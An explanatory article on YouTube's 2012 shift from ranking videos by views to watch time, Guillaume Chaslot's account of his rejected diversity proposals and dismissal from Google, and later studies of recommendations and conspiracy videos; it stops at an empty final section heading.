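# Guillaume Chaslot's account of YouTube's watch-time objective and his dismissal from Google

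## How YouTube moved from counting views to counting watch time

Guillaume Chaslot is a French computer scientist who worked on YouTube's video recommendations from 2010 and left Google, the site's owner, in 2013. He alleges that Google built the recommendation system to maximise the time people spent watching, rejected his proposals for more varied recommendations, and fired him for pressing them. In 2012, while he worked there, YouTube stopped ranking videos mainly by clicks and began ranking them mainly by watch time, the minutes viewers spend watching.

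### How a recommender system works

A recommender system is software that chooses which videos to offer a viewer and in what order. On YouTube, it fills the homepage and the "up next" list of videos shown beside or after the one playing. Cristos Goodrow, the engineer who took over YouTube's search and recommendations in 2011, later wrote in a YouTube blog post, *On YouTube's recommendation system*, that recommendations account for more viewing than search or channel subscriptions do.

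YouTube has too many videos to evaluate each one for every visitor, so its recommendation system first selects a smaller pool of candidates. It then predicts how the viewer would respond to each candidate and sorts the pool by that prediction. Engineers decide what the system should predict by choosing a quantity, called the objective, for it to maximise. A system that maximises clicks can rank the same videos for the same viewers quite differently from one that maximises minutes watched.

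According to *Recommender systems in industrial contexts* (2012), YouTube's recommendation system around 2010 counted how often users watched both videos in a given pair within a short period, usually 24 hours. It linked pairs with high counts as neighbours in a graph. To recommend videos to a user, it collected the neighbours of videos they had watched and ranked them, using popularity as one factor. These recommendations produced about 60% of the clicks on the homepage.

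This technique is called collaborative filtering, and it needs little knowledge of the videos themselves. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Cristos Goodrow* episode, Goodrow recalls a researcher who was sure that YouTube served bilingual people badly. When she tested it on the spot, an academic topic in English brought up English suggestions, and a baklava recipe in Turkish brought up Turkish ones. Nobody had programmed the system to handle language; the graph reflected the fact that people who watch Turkish cooking videos tend to watch other Turkish videos.

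Viewers' watching habits determined which videos entered the pool. YouTube then ranked those videos according to its objective, which in 2011 was views.

### The fault in counting views

Business Insider interviewed Goodrow in 2015 for *The 'terrifying' moment in 2012 when YouTube changed its entire philosophy*, which reports that the team put views above all else when he arrived. Engineers had applied machine learning to the recommendations to maximise clicks, and the view count rose sharply. But a view showed only that somebody had started a video, so an uploader could get one with a title and thumbnail (the still image that advertises a video) that promised something the video did not contain.

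In the post on the recommendation system, Goodrow gives the example of a tennis fan in 2011 who wants highlights from that year's Wimbledon. The fan clicks on what looks like match footage and gets a person in a bedroom talking about the match. The next recommendation is another fan talking. The viewer finds the footage only after several more tries. Each unwanted video still gained a view, so the system counted it as a success even though it had frustrated the viewer.

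Goodrow had come to YouTube in February 2011 from Google Product Search. That September he sent the site's leaders an email that began, "All other things being equal, our goal is to increase [video] watch time." *OKR's, YouTube and the Danger of Unintended Consequences*, an essay that draws on John Doerr's management book *Measure What Matters*, quotes the email. (OKRs, or objectives and key results, are the targets that Google's teams set themselves.) Goodrow reasoned that viewers who stay with a video have probably got more from it than those who leave after a few seconds. He did not treat the link as exact. In the podcast he admits that he once sat through *Under Siege 2* on late-night television and wished the next day that he had gone to bed. YouTube later added satisfaction signals such as survey answers.

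YouTube also had commercial reasons, which it stated openly in 2012. In *YouTube Now: Why We Focus on Watch Time*, it told video creators that more watching would mean more revenue for them. It also compared itself with television. Its viewers watched over 4 billion hours a month, but the average household watched several hours of television a day, and YouTube said it had "a lot of growing to do" to become the most important medium in more people's lives. Business Insider explained that the longer someone watches a video, the better the chance of placing an advertisement in it, and the longer they stay on the site, the more advertisements they see.

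By 2019 YouTube's explanation had narrowed. A spokeswoman told Fortune (2019) that the change was meant to reduce clickbait, the deceptive kind of video that Goodrow's tennis fan kept running into. That was certainly one purpose, but not the only one YouTube had given at the time. Better matches and more advertising would both have justified the change, so it is impossible to tell from the public statements which mattered more to the people who approved it.

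### The changes of 2012

YouTube made the switch in stages. It announced the first in *Changes to Related and Recommended Videos* (2012), which covered the list to the right of the player and homepage recommendations. The company wrote that the system had until then served videos based on how many clicks they received. Starting the following week, it would prioritize time watched but still use clicks.

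The exact day of the change is slightly uncertain. The copy of that announcement on YouTube's British creator blog is dated 12 March 2012, which would put the change in the week of 19 March, while Business Insider gives 15 March. The British copy may have been posted late. YouTube's August post appeared on the same blog only on 6 September, and a similar delay in March would make the two dates agree.

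*Why We Focus on Watch Time* followed in August. Eric Meyerson, then head of creator marketing communications, wrote it, according to Adweek's *YouTube Puts More Focus On Time Watched Over Views*. YouTube changed its search ranking last, and described this in *YouTube search, now optimized for time watched* as a continuation of the March change. Tubefilter's *YouTube Optimizes Search Results By Factoring In Time Watched* (2012) reported the search change on 12 October.

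According to the August post, YouTube wanted suggestions that increased a viewer's total time on the site, "not only on the next view, but also successive views thereafter." Some uploaders had begun to shorten their videos so that a larger share of viewers would reach the end, and others had begun to lengthen theirs. YouTube told both groups that they had misread the system, because it rewarded a video's contribution to a longer viewing session.

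Views immediately fell by about 20%. Uploaders called to report that something on the site had broken. One, whose videos Goodrow described as misleading, told him that he had quit his job to make them and could no longer pay his mortgage. YouTube kept the change. When it offered custom thumbnails to more of its partners that September, it promised in *Expanding custom thumbnails to more partners* (2012) to keep favouring thumbnails that led people to watch over those that led them to click and leave.

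Sources conflict on whether total viewing time rose in those first months. YouTube wrote in August that it had risen immediately. Softpedia's *The site is emphasizing time spent watching as opposed to clicks*, from the same year, reports that total time fell, while the average view lengthened from 3.39 minutes in January to 3.95. That increase of about 17%, combined with a 20% loss of views, would mean total viewing fell by roughly 7%, though the two figures come from different sources and cover different periods. Softpedia's numbers also cast doubt on Business Insider's statement that the average view had grown to four minutes from one minute a year earlier, because the average was already 3.39 minutes in January, before the March switch. Watch time rose steeply over the longer term, and by 2015 YouTube was reporting growth of 50% a year.

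### A billion hours a day

Watch time soon became a company target as well as a ranking rule. In 2012 Shishir Mehrotra, then a YouTube executive, set the goal of a billion hours of viewing a day by the end of 2016. Shortform's *Marketing OKR Examples*, a summary of Doerr's account, describes this as a tenfold increase to a level still below 20% of television viewing. The August 2012 post's figure of 4 billion hours a month, or about 130 million a day, supports the scale of that increase.

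YouTube was a third of the way to its goal by 2014, MediaPost reports. Susan Wojcicki, who became chief executive that year, inherited the goal and embraced it, reasoning that "such a clear and measurable objective would energize people." The team sometimes accepted changes that reduced watch time in the short run, but according to Shortform it always calculated the effect on watch time before making a decision. In 2016, with the deadline close, the team made some 150 small changes, each worth about 0.2%, or about 35% in total if the gains compound. The site passed a billion hours in October, two months early.

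Goodrow (2017), in *You know what's cool?*, announced the milestone the following February and said time spent was a better measure than views of "whether a viewer really enjoyed it." The goal also affected decisions well outside the recommendations team. Fortune reported in 2019 that YouTube used its corporate metrics to guide most business and technical decisions, from the design of the recommendation system to how it paid its staff.

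### How the objective enters the model

The change could reverse the ranking of two videos. Suppose YouTube shows each video 1,000 times. Video A has a lurid thumbnail and gets 100 clicks, but people watch for an average of 1 minute. Video B gets 50 clicks, and people watch for an average of 4 minutes. Ranking by views puts A first, with 100 views to B's 50, while ranking by watch time puts B first, with 200 minutes to A's 100.

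A working system has to make this comparison for each viewer before they click. The best public description of how YouTube did this is *Deep Neural Networks for YouTube Recommendations*, by the Google engineers Covington, Adams and Sargin (2016). They published it three years after Chaslot left, and it does not describe the code he worked on. Their system used deep learning (neural networks with many layers) and replaced simpler models that had also predicted watch time.

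One network picks a few hundred candidates out of millions of videos, using the viewer's watch history, search history and demographic details. A second network ranks them, and its aim, as quoted in The Morning Paper's *Deep neural networks for YouTube recommendations* (2016), is "to predict expected watch time." The most informative of the ranking network's hundreds of inputs describe what the viewer has already done with similar videos, such as how many they have watched from the same channel and how recently they watched one on the same topic. If the viewer has just passed over a recommendation, it drops down the list the next time the page loads.

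The network learns from past impressions, an impression being one occasion on which YouTube shows a viewer a video's title and thumbnail. The engineers trained it with a variant of logistic regression, a standard method for estimating the probability of a yes-or-no event, here a click. In the ordinary version every impression counts once. If a video has N impressions and k clicks, the model learns odds of k / (N − k), clicks divided by non-clicks. Covington and colleagues changed the weights. An impression without a click still counts as 1, but an impression with a click counts as the time the viewer then spent watching. The odds become:

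odds = total watch time / (N − k)

Zhan, Pei and colleagues (2022), in *Deconfounding Duration Bias in Watch-time Prediction for Video Recommendation*, show why this is nearly the quantity the engineers wanted. Dividing the top and bottom by N makes the top the average watch time per impression and the bottom 1 minus the click rate. When few impressions lead to a click, the bottom is close to 1, so the odds are close to the expected watch time. Zhan and colleagues put YouTube's click rate at around 1%, which makes the error about 1% too.

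For video B the odds are 200/950, or 0.21, compared with a true figure of 0.20 minutes per impression. For video A they are 100/900, or 0.11, compared with 0.10. The errors are larger here because the invented click rates are high. They inflate A's figure a little more than B's, but B's is still much higher.

YouTube set the final order of videos with a score that was "generally a simple function of expected watch time per impression," according to a passage of the paper quoted in Tubefilter's *Reverse Engineering The YouTube Algorithm* (2017). Engineers kept adjusting the score after tests on live traffic. Clicks still mattered, since a video that nobody opens gets no watch time, but they now counted in proportion to how long people watched afterward.

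The weights favour longer videos. Someone who watches half of a 4-minute video contributes 2 minutes to the total, while someone who watches half of a 20-minute video contributes 10, even if both were equally interested. Zhan and colleagues, most of whom worked at the Chinese video app Kuaishou, found that its recommendations shifted steadily towards longer videos over 11 months in which the platform was trying to raise watch time. They argue that each round of training on such data strengthens the shift. Kuaishou shows its videos one at a time on a full screen, so its figures cannot be used as estimates for YouTube. YouTube had warned uploaders in 2012 that padding a video might only drive viewers away. That can happen when a video drags, but the 2016 formula still gives a long video a heavier weight than a short one that holds its audience equally well.

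## Chaslot's account of his work, his proposals and his dismissal

Chaslot told the San Francisco public broadcaster KQED that he wrote his computer science doctorate on the most complex topic he could find, the board game Go, which no computer could then master. He then took a job at YouTube, where he began working on the recommendation algorithms in 2010. He enjoyed it at first. The pay was good and his co-workers were very smart.

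Chaslot's team was tasked with raising viewing time. In a podcast interview with Lorica (2018), *The importance of transparency and user control in machine learning*, he said the engineers wanted an algorithm that "kept people online the longest." When the results looked strange, the engineers blamed the users. If the system recommended violent videos, they concluded that users must be violent and that the algorithm only mirrored society. Chaslot came to think that the mirror was distorted, enlarging some parts of life and hiding others.

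Chaslot told KQED that YouTube's algorithms, and the advertising model behind them, were promoting videos about a flat earth and about vaccines causing illness. He wanted to build algorithms that would get people out of filter bubbles, in which viewers get only material that matches what they already watch or believe. He expected his colleagues to see that his solutions could work, but his manager told him it was not a good idea to work on this. He went ahead anyway, and he says Google fired him shortly afterwards.

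He gave a similar account to the journalist Mathew Ingram for Columbia Journalism Review's *Fake news is part of a bigger problem* (2018). He said many of the videos the software promoted were inaccurate reports from dubious websites, and he looked for ways to recommend better ones. By his account, his superiors only wanted ideas to keep people on the platform longer. "All the things I proposed about ways to recommend quality were rejected," he said.

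YouTube told MIT Technology Review (2018) that it used to focus on watch time, which is consistent with Chaslot's account of the objective. Chaslot is the only source for the manager's advice and the rejections. None of these outlets names the manager or quotes a colleague who was present.

### Why variety costs watch time

Chaslot argues that a system that maximises watch time will keep opposing views from people without anyone intending it. He told The Daily Beast that if a viewer was drawn to flat-earth theories, "it was bad for watch-time to recommend anti-Flat Earth videos," so the system did not recommend them.

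Some invented figures show how this works. Suppose YouTube has five places to fill in the up next list of a viewer who believes the earth is flat. The viewer clicks on 10% of the flat-earth videos in such lists and watches each for an average of 12 minutes, so one of these is worth 0.10 × 12 = 1.2 expected minutes. The viewer clicks on only 4% of rebuttals and gives up after 5 minutes, so a rebuttal is worth 0.04 × 5 = 0.2. The expected totals are:

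five flat-earth videos: 5 × 1.2 = 6.0 minutes

four flat-earth videos and one rebuttal: (4 × 1.2) + 0.2 = 5.0 minutes

Adding one rebuttal to the list reduces its expected viewing time by a sixth. If lists like this accounted for 1% of all viewing on the site, adding a rebuttal to each would lower YouTube's total by about 0.17%. That loss would have cancelled most of one of the 0.2% gains the team was making in 2016.

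The calculation assumes that each video adds its minutes independently of the others, but in practice five similar videos compete for the same click. A viewer who already has four flat-earth videos to choose from may not miss the fifth, in which case replacing it with the rebuttal would reduce watch time by much less than a minute and might even increase it. A ranking system can account for this only if it evaluates the list as a whole. The 2016 system scored each video separately, so it would still rank a fifth flat-earth video above the rebuttal.

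Chaslot also argues that some videos benefit by changing what people watch afterwards. He reasons that a viewer who comes to believe that the media are lying will use other media less and spend more time on YouTube. He told KQED that this is "a super-cool win" for the algorithm. YouTube's 2012 policy of favouring longer sessions would reward such a video if it has the effect he describes. But he gave KQED and Lorica only the reasoning, with no measurements from his time at the company.

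### What he proposed

Chaslot has made few technical details of his proposals public. The most specific account, in MIT Technology Review, describes a prototype he built at YouTube in 2011. It worked with people's Google search results and took their search history into account. Someone who searched for "Ford Focus" would first see results about that car. Results about cars in general would appear further down, followed by results related to the person's earlier searches, such as ice skating.

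The prototype widened the range of results in steps, and users decided how far to go by scrolling. It did not solve the flat-earth case, because the material at the bottom of the page came from the user's own past interests. A flat-earth believer who had once looked up ice skating would have found ice skating there, but not necessarily astronomy. The magazine does not explain how Chaslot would have adapted the tool to YouTube's up next list, and it gives no test results or estimate of how much the change would have reduced watch time.

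"It's easy to build tools to get people outside of their filter bubbles," Chaslot told the magazine. Goodrow considers it hard. He says on the Lex Fridman Podcast that YouTube had been working on how to introduce diversity for "all the eight years" he had been there. Adding random variety is trivial, he says, but a video picked that way from the billions on the site would probably not even be in the viewer's language. A useful suggestion has to be fairly different from what the viewer has watched but still likely to be watched.

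Goodrow describes several ways of finding such videos. YouTube began by suggesting related videos from other channels, so that a fan of a mathematics channel might discover one about science. To suggest less closely related videos, it groups videos into clusters and measures how often people who watch one cluster also watch a very different one. If science viewers also like jazz, the system can occasionally offer them a jazz video. It also compares people with similar viewing histories and looks for topics that one has enjoyed and another has not yet tried.

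All these methods select videos that the viewer will probably watch. They may raise watch time in the long run, since people's interests change and, as Goodrow says, YouTube has to change with them. A rebuttal shown to a committed believer does not meet Goodrow's standard, because the believer will probably ignore it. YouTube could therefore have worked on diversity throughout those years, as Goodrow says, while refusing any variety that reduced viewing, as Chaslot says. They disagree over whether YouTube should ever have accepted less viewing in exchange for more variety.

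It is less clear how far Chaslot's proposals dealt with false or extreme videos. The prototype addressed narrowness, and in his 2018 interview with Ingram he spoke of quality. Ingram's later articles in Columbia Journalism Review use stronger terms. *What YouTube doesn't say when it announces the removal of offensive videos* (2019) says that Chaslot had offered to keep offensive content out of the recommendations. *The YouTube 'radicalization engine' debate continues* (2020) says that he had raised concerns about radicalization and disinformation. Both articles support these claims with quotations from the 2018 interview, so they add little independent evidence of what he had proposed.

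*But there are so many of them* gives another version of his story, in which Chaslot says he discovered how severe the problem was after his dismissal, on a long bus ride through France in 2014. The man next to him was watching one video after another about a secret government plan to kill a quarter of the population. Chaslot may well have noticed conspiracy videos at work and understood only later how badly they could affect someone. Still, the bus story and the prototype suggest that variety was his main concern at YouTube and that misinformation became more important to him after he left.

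### Whether watch time was already the goal

Chaslot's dates are hard to reconcile with YouTube's. VICE News' *How YouTube's algorithm prioritizes conspiracy theories* reports that he worked on the recommendation algorithm in 2010, and that watch time was the one key metric when he was at the company. KQED and The Daily Beast also date his work on recommendations to 2010, while MIT Technology Review places him at YouTube in 2011 and then at Google until 2013. YouTube did not announce the switch to watch time until March 2012, and when Goodrow arrived in February 2011, he found a team that put views first. If Chaslot means that YouTube already ranked recommendations by watch time in 2010, he is almost certainly wrong.

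The autumn of 2011 fits much better. That September, six months before the public change, Goodrow sent his email proposing watch time as the goal, and engineers would have needed some of those months to build and test the new ranking. If Chaslot was still on the team, he could have been working towards watch time while the public site ranked by clicks. He also stayed at Google through the switch, and may have merged the two periods when he described them years later.

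YouTube was interested in long viewing before it adopted the watch-time metric. A feature article carried by VideoNuze reports that YouTube's executives sensed from the beginning that recommendations could fuel long binges. Engineers could have heard in 2010 that the company wanted people to stay longer, even though it was not yet measuring the software's success that way.

The exact month matters most for the prototype, which Chaslot dates only to 2011. If his managers turned it down in the spring, they were probably judging it by views. His argument about variety would still hold under that objective. In the invented example, five flat-earth videos bring 0.50 expected clicks, and replacing one with a rebuttal lowers this to 0.44, a loss of 12%, compared with 17% for watch time. If few people watched both kinds of video, the collaborative filtering of 2010 might not have selected the rebuttal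 as a candidate at all. The date of the switch therefore affects Chaslot's explanation of why managers refused to act on his complaint about filter bubbles, but not the complaint itself.

### What other insiders report

Chaslot told Columbia Journalism Review that people inside the big platforms wanted to build better tools, but that the companies had no incentive to try. *Spotlight on fake news and disinformation turns toward YouTube* (Ingram, 2018) recounts a proposal described by Hunter Walk, a former head of product at YouTube. Walk suggested running articles from Google News, or even tweets, beside conspiracy videos to counter them, so that YouTube would not have to take the videos down, but YouTube never adopted the idea.

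Walk's story supports Chaslot's on one point, which is that someone far more senior also failed to get a proposal of this kind adopted. But Walk attributes this to Google's executives caring more about the growth of Google+, the company's social network, than about fixing YouTube, not to watch time. Ingram does not give a date for the proposal.

More former employees spoke to Bloomberg for a report in April 2019. According to Columbia Journalism Review's summary of the report, several senior people had left YouTube over the previous year, citing its lack of action on misinformation. Bloomberg's sources, most of them anonymous, said that Wojcicki and her team had repeatedly brushed off their concerns because the company needed to increase engagement. One said that YouTube "prioritized chasing profits" over the safety of its users.

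These complaints about Wojcicki's team closely resemble what Chaslot says about his own managers. They cannot confirm what happened to him, because Wojcicki became chief executive in 2014, a year after he left. But they make his account more plausible, since they suggest that other employees later met the same resistance. The anonymous former staff may have grievances of their own, but their claims are harder to dismiss because several of them describe the same priority.

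### Why Google dismissed him

Chaslot's explanations of his dismissal vary. In KQED's version, he pursued a project that his manager had advised him to leave alone. He told MIT Technology Review that Google fired him for trying to give users more control over the algorithms that recommend content. *An enigmatic algorithm* (klaudjaz, 2019) reports his claim that he was fired for asking too many questions about how the company managed the algorithm. That essay cites no interview for the claim, which makes it the weakest of the three.

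Chaslot gave Columbia Journalism Review a reason for his dismissal that sounds less favourable to him. Google let its engineers spend part of their working hours, known as "20-percent time," on their own projects. He said he spent so much of this time on his proposals that the company eventually let him go for underperformance.

These explanations can all be true. An engineer who keeps working on a project against his manager's advice, and presses colleagues about it, has less time for his assigned job. His manager can then rate his work as poor, and the engineer can reasonably feel that he lost his job because of the project. The account involving side projects also helps explain the timeline. KQED reports that Chaslot was fired shortly after he decided to continue, but he built the prototype in 2011 and left in 2013. MIT Technology Review reports that he also worked on display advertising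 at Google. If he moved there from YouTube and kept developing recommendation ideas on the side, he could still have been pressing them in 2013 with a manager whose team had little use for them. None of the outlets reports this sequence, but it would account for both the delay and the complaint about his performance.

The remaining dispute is whether Google would have kept Chaslot if he had spent the same hours on a side project that did not threaten viewing time. If so, poor performance was a pretext. If Google dismissed other engineers for similarly neglecting their assigned work, he lost his job over how he used his time, whatever the merits of his ideas. His performance reviews and his manager's testimony could help settle this, but the articles contain neither.

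They also contain no statement from Google that it fired him for underperformance. Chaslot himself made that reason public, which counts somewhat in his favour, since he had little to gain by volunteering it. When MIT Technology Review asked about his claim that Google had fired him over user control, neither Google nor YouTube addressed it. YouTube instead described how recommendations had changed since his time there. Their silence does not confirm his version, because companies often decline to discuss why an employee left.

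## YouTube's reply that its system changed, and the evidence

When MIT Technology Review asked about Chaslot's criticisms in April 2018, YouTube answered that its recommendation system had "changed substantially" and no longer worked as it had five years earlier, when he worked there. The company said it had once focused on watch time and now also considered viewer satisfaction. A month earlier, it had told VICE News that watch time was still a factor.

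In 2019 YouTube also said that extreme videos do not keep people watching longer than other videos do, that its recommendations offer a range of views from which people choose, and that it could not reproduce most of the findings of AlgoTransparency, Chaslot's record of what the site recommends. In these replies YouTube disputed his explanation of what the watch-time objective did to viewers and his evidence that the damage continued after he left. It did not deny that watch time was the top priority while he was there, and it came close to confirming this in its 2018 reply.

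### Satisfaction signals

A YouTube spokeswoman said the company changed its recommendation software in 2016 to "focus on satisfaction," which it judged from viewer surveys, shares, likes and dislikes (Bergen and Shaw, 2019, *YouTube Now Tracks ‘Quality Watch Time’*).

Goodrow described how YouTube uses viewer surveys in his post on the recommendation system, also published in French as Google's *À propos du système de recommandation de YouTube* (2021). YouTube asks some viewers to rate a video from one to five stars and counts their viewing as "valued watchtime" only if they give it four or five. Because most people never fill in a survey, YouTube trains a model on these ratings to predict what everyone else would have given.

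YouTube has not published the formula that combines this prediction with its others, but a simple version shows how the prediction could change a ranking. Suppose a viewer would watch video C for 20 minutes, with a 30% chance of rating it highly, and video D for 10 minutes, with an 80% chance. Ranking by watch time puts C first. Multiplying the minutes by the chance of a high rating gives C a score of 6 and D a score of 8, which puts D first. But if the viewer would watch C for 30 minutes, C would score 9 and rank first again, so this system would still reward watch time, though less for videos that viewers are unlikely to rate highly.

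In 2016 YouTube was still working towards its billion-hour target, so it had not stopped pursuing watch time, whatever else it added that year. Bergen and Shaw reported in April 2019 that the company had since introduced two more internal measures. One tracked all the time people spent on the site, including on comments. The other was "quality watch time," which YouTube was still defining. The company would not say whether it had abandoned plain watch time.

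Satisfaction signals do more to address the complaint that YouTube wastes people's time than the complaint about conspiracy videos, because a committed flat-earth believer will probably give a flat-earth video five stars. Becca Lewis, a Stanford researcher, made this point to Bergen and Shaw about Red Ice TV, a channel that critics accuse of promoting white supremacy. Its audience rated it highly, with over 30 times as many likes as dislikes on its five latest videos.

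Watch time is less prominent in YouTube's later descriptions of its system, but they still include it. Google's leaflet *How YouTube recommends videos*, undated but from 2021 or later, lists three measures of a video's performance: whether people choose it, how long they watch it, and whether they enjoy it. The marketing newsletter AdOutreach quotes YouTube's director of growth as saying that the system learns how much each factor matters in a given context. For example, watch time may matter more on a television than on a phone, or more for podcasts than for music.

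### Whether extreme videos hold viewers longer

Neal Mohan, then YouTube's chief product officer, told the New York Times in 2019 that extreme content does not drive "a higher version of engagement." If he was right, maximising watch time would not generally have favoured such content. A Google spokesperson made a similar argument at a conference that May, saying that the company's own studies found more engagement with quality content. *‘YouTube recommendations are toxic,’ says dev who worked on the algorithm* (2019) reports that Google would not tell TNW whether borderline videos, those that come close to breaking the rules, were more engaging on YouTube. Chaslot preferred to believe Mark Zuckerberg, who had said that borderline content was more engaging on Facebook. Zuckerberg's statement is weak evidence about YouTube, where people watch for different reasons, but Google's unpublished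 studies are not much stronger.

Mohan's claim could also be true on average without refuting Chaslot's argument. Suppose 1,000 people try a flat-earth video. Twenty are believers who watch for 12 minutes, and the other 980 stop after 1 minute. The average is 1.22 minutes, so by Mohan's measure the video is less engaging than a news video that everyone watches for 4 minutes. But YouTube ranks videos separately for each viewer, and the 20 believers watch the flat-earth video for three times as long as the news video.

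YouTube's point about choice has a similar weakness. The company said that recommendations span a spectrum of opinion and that users decide what to engage with. Faddoul, Chaslot and Farid (2020) answered in *A longitudinal analysis of YouTube's promotion of conspiracy videos* that people tend to pick what already fits their view of the world. The journalist Brian Feldman, cited in Columbia Journalism Review, pointed out that with autoplay on, the next video starts without anyone choosing it. Viewers' interests plainly shape what YouTube offers them, but Chaslot's complaint is that the system exaggerates some of those interests, which it can do even when its recommendations include several opinions.

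### How AlgoTransparency works

After he left Google, Chaslot no longer had access to its data, so he wrote software that imitates a viewer. The program searches YouTube for a topic, such as a candidate's name, and then clicks on the first recommended video six times in a row. According to AlgoTransparency, the program does this many times and averages the results. AlgoTransparency lists the videos that keep recurring on different paths as the most recommended. The program's account has no viewing history, so YouTube cannot tailor the suggestions to past viewing.

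Chaslot also compared the twenty videos YouTube recommended most with the results of Google and YouTube searches for the same words. Responsible Intelligent Systems' *Youtube and alternative facts* (2017) reports his finding that 70% of the videos recommended after a video on climate change called climate change a hoax. The comparison with search is useful because YouTube might just have held many such videos. If a search returned few of them and the recommendations included many, the number of such videos on YouTube could not fully explain the recommendations.

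Chaslot's best-known result concerns the 2016 American presidential election. In a post quoted in The Markup's *Investigating YouTube’s Ideological “Rabbit Hole”* (2022), he wrote that on the eve of the vote, more than 80% of the recommended videos favoured Donald Trump, whether the program first searched for "Trump" or "Clinton." He described a large proportion of them as divisive and fake news.

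Both searches gave the same answer, which suggests that the recommendations converged on one set of videos but does not explain why. Pro-Trump videos may have been more numerous or more popular that autumn, and a system that counted clicks could have produced the same pattern. Chaslot's team repeated the exercise for the 2017 French presidential election. In MediaShift (2017), they asked whether measures like watch time led YouTube to promote the most populist candidates. It was fair to pose this as a question, because a crawl of this kind cannot isolate the effect of the watch-time objective.

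Google made a broader objection after Chaslot reported in 2019 that more channels led to a video by RT, the Russian state broadcaster, than to any other analysis of the Mueller report. By then AlgoTransparency was counting how many channels' videos led to a given recommendation. Google told TNW that it had been unable to reproduce the result, "as with most assertions made by AlgoTransparency," and that the method did not reflect how recommendations work. Chaslot replied that he would love to know about any discrepancies and that Google could settle the matter by publishing what it recommends, which it did not do. Google's failure to reproduce the result carries little weight because nobody outside the company can see what it tried.

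Academics have made a stronger criticism. Megan Brown, a researcher at New York University, told The Markup that bots can test YouTube's default settings but lack the account history that shapes what people normally see. The 80% figure therefore describes what a new user might have seen by always following the first suggestion, not what American voters saw.

### The cut in borderline recommendations

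On 25 January 2019 YouTube announced that it would reduce recommendations of borderline content and of videos that could misinform people in harmful ways. Its examples were phony miracle cures, claims that the earth is flat and blatantly false claims about events like 9/11. The videos would stay on the site. James Hale reported for Tubefilter that Chaslot wrote on Twitter, "YouTube's announcement is a great victory which will save thousands."

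YouTube said in June that the change had cut watch time from recommendations of borderline videos by over 50%, and in December it raised the figure to 70%. The figure covers only US viewing that came from recommendations of channels the viewer did not subscribe to. YouTube later set a goal of keeping borderline videos reached through such recommendations below 0.5% of views.

Faddoul and colleagues checked YouTube's claim from outside the company. Chaslot, a co-author, had an obvious interest in the result, but the team published its list of channels and its training data. They began with 250 of the most subscribed English-language channels, followed recommendations until they had 12,000 channels, and kept about 1,100 that covered news and information. Every day from October 2018 to February 2020, their software opened each channel's latest video and collected the first 20 recommendations,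 for a total of more than 8 million.

A classifier then estimated how likely each of the most recommended videos was to promote a conspiracy theory. It used the title, description, tags, transcript and comments, and gave the comments the most weight. When the researchers checked it by hand, 78% of the videos it flagged did promote conspiracy theories, and it correctly identified 86% of the conspiratorial videos. It sometimes flagged videos that debunked conspiracy theories, so the researchers weighted each flagged video by its estimated likelihood of promoting one.

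Conspiracy videos peaked at almost 10% of recommendations in late 2018 and fell to 3% around the beginning of June 2019, a bigger drop than YouTube claimed at the time. But the researchers also calculated a figure that gave more weight to recommendations beside popular videos, since more people see those. This figure peaked at about 6%, reached its low point in May 2019, and then rose again. By the end of the study it was only 40% lower than when YouTube announced the change.

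The 40% drop and YouTube's 70% drop can both be right, because Faddoul and colleagues counted how often YouTube recommended the videos, while YouTube counted the minutes people spent watching them. If 60 of every 100 recommendations remained, and each led to half as much viewing as before, watch time would fall by 70%. Even so, the improvement is less impressive than YouTube's figure makes it seem.

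Chaslot's argument depends less on the exact size of the cut than on how YouTube made it. The ten channels that had supplied over 20% of the recommended conspiracy videos before April 2019 supplied less than 0.5% afterwards. Five others, including Fox News and Science Channel, went from under 0.5% to 25%. Flat-earth, miracle-cure and 9/11 videos were rarely recommended, and the team found no conspiracy videos among the recommendations about the new coronavirus. Videos about QAnon, the conspiracy theory built on an anonymous user's coded messages, were still recommended. YouTube appears to have filtered selected channels and subjects while leaving the rest of its ranking system unchanged.

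Chaslot's own view became less favourable within about a year. In TNW's *Algorithm researcher says ‘lying on YouTube is still a profitable business’* (2020), he said that broader recommendations were "not as efficient with watch time," the same reason he gives for YouTube's refusal of his proposals. In a later, undated EU DisinfoLab profile, *The many faces fighting disinformation*, he said that algorithms without quality information in their objective "will naturally favour disinformation." He credited YouTube with changing its algorithm 30 times over terrorist videos in 2017, but complained that it had not done the same for the flat-earth material he had brought to its attention.

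### Tests on real viewing histories

Chaslot's wider claim is that YouTube draws people down rabbit holes, chains of recommendations that become steadily narrower or more extreme. Brown and her colleagues at New York University tested this in the autumn of 2020 and describe the test in Brookings' *Echo chambers, rabbit holes, and ideological bias*. They recruited 527 YouTube users, who installed a browser extension that recorded their recommendations. Each user started from one of 25 videos and then clicked on 20 recommendations, always in the same assigned position, such as third. YouTube could still use participants' real histories to make recommendations, but participants could not choose which ones to follow.

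The researchers scored the recommended videos on a left-right political scale, using a model trained on videos shared in political communities on Reddit. They counted a path as a rabbit hole if its final recommendations were narrow in range and more extreme than 95% of all those in the study. Only 14 people, about 3%, ended up in one. Liberals and conservatives received slightly different videos, with much overlap, and everyone's recommendations drifted a little to the right.

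This is good evidence against the idea that YouTube was radicalising most of its users in 2020, but a less direct test of Chaslot's own examples. The scale measured political ideology, and a flat-earth video has no obvious place on it, so a participant could have moved towards such videos without scoring as extreme. Because the clicks were fixed, the study also left out the feedback loop in which viewers choose what appeals to them and the system learns from their choices. Even 3% of YouTube's audience would be millions of people, although a sample recruited through Facebook advertisements cannot support a precise estimate.

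Most of the same team studied a conspiracy theory directly in *Election Fraud, YouTube, and Public Perception of the Legitimacy of President Biden* (Bisbee, Brown and colleagues). Among 361 users in late 2020, those who doubted the presidential election's legitimacy received more recommendations about it than those who did not. This resembles the filter bubble Chaslot describes, at least in the subject of the recommendations.

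To find out whether the system or the viewer is responsible, researchers need to know what the same person would have watched without the recommendations. *Causally estimating the effect of YouTube's recommender system using counterfactual bots* (Hosseinmardi, 2024) used groups of four bots to estimate this. All four first watched the same real user's history. One then kept watching what that user had actually watched, while the other three followed simple rules, such as choosing the top video in the up next list or a random one from the homepage. On average, the bots that relied on recommendations watched less partisan content than the one that copied the user, and the difference was greatest for heavy consumers of partisan videos.

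By contrast, Schellingerhout's 2023 audit, *Accounting for Personalization in Personalization Algorithms*, concluded that YouTube was prone to "strong, potentially pernicious recommendation patterns," and that reversing such a pattern was much harder than creating it. Both results can be true, since YouTube can recommend a lot of what people have watched but still less of it than they would choose themselves. Hosseinmardi's experiment is better evidence about cause because it compares the recommendations with a real person's choices. Given its results, Chaslot's claim about believers holds up better than his claim about everyone else. Faddoul and colleagues also found that someone who clicked on a conspiracy video was likely to be offered another, though less likely by 2020 than in 2018.

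### Why later studies cannot settle 2010 to 2013

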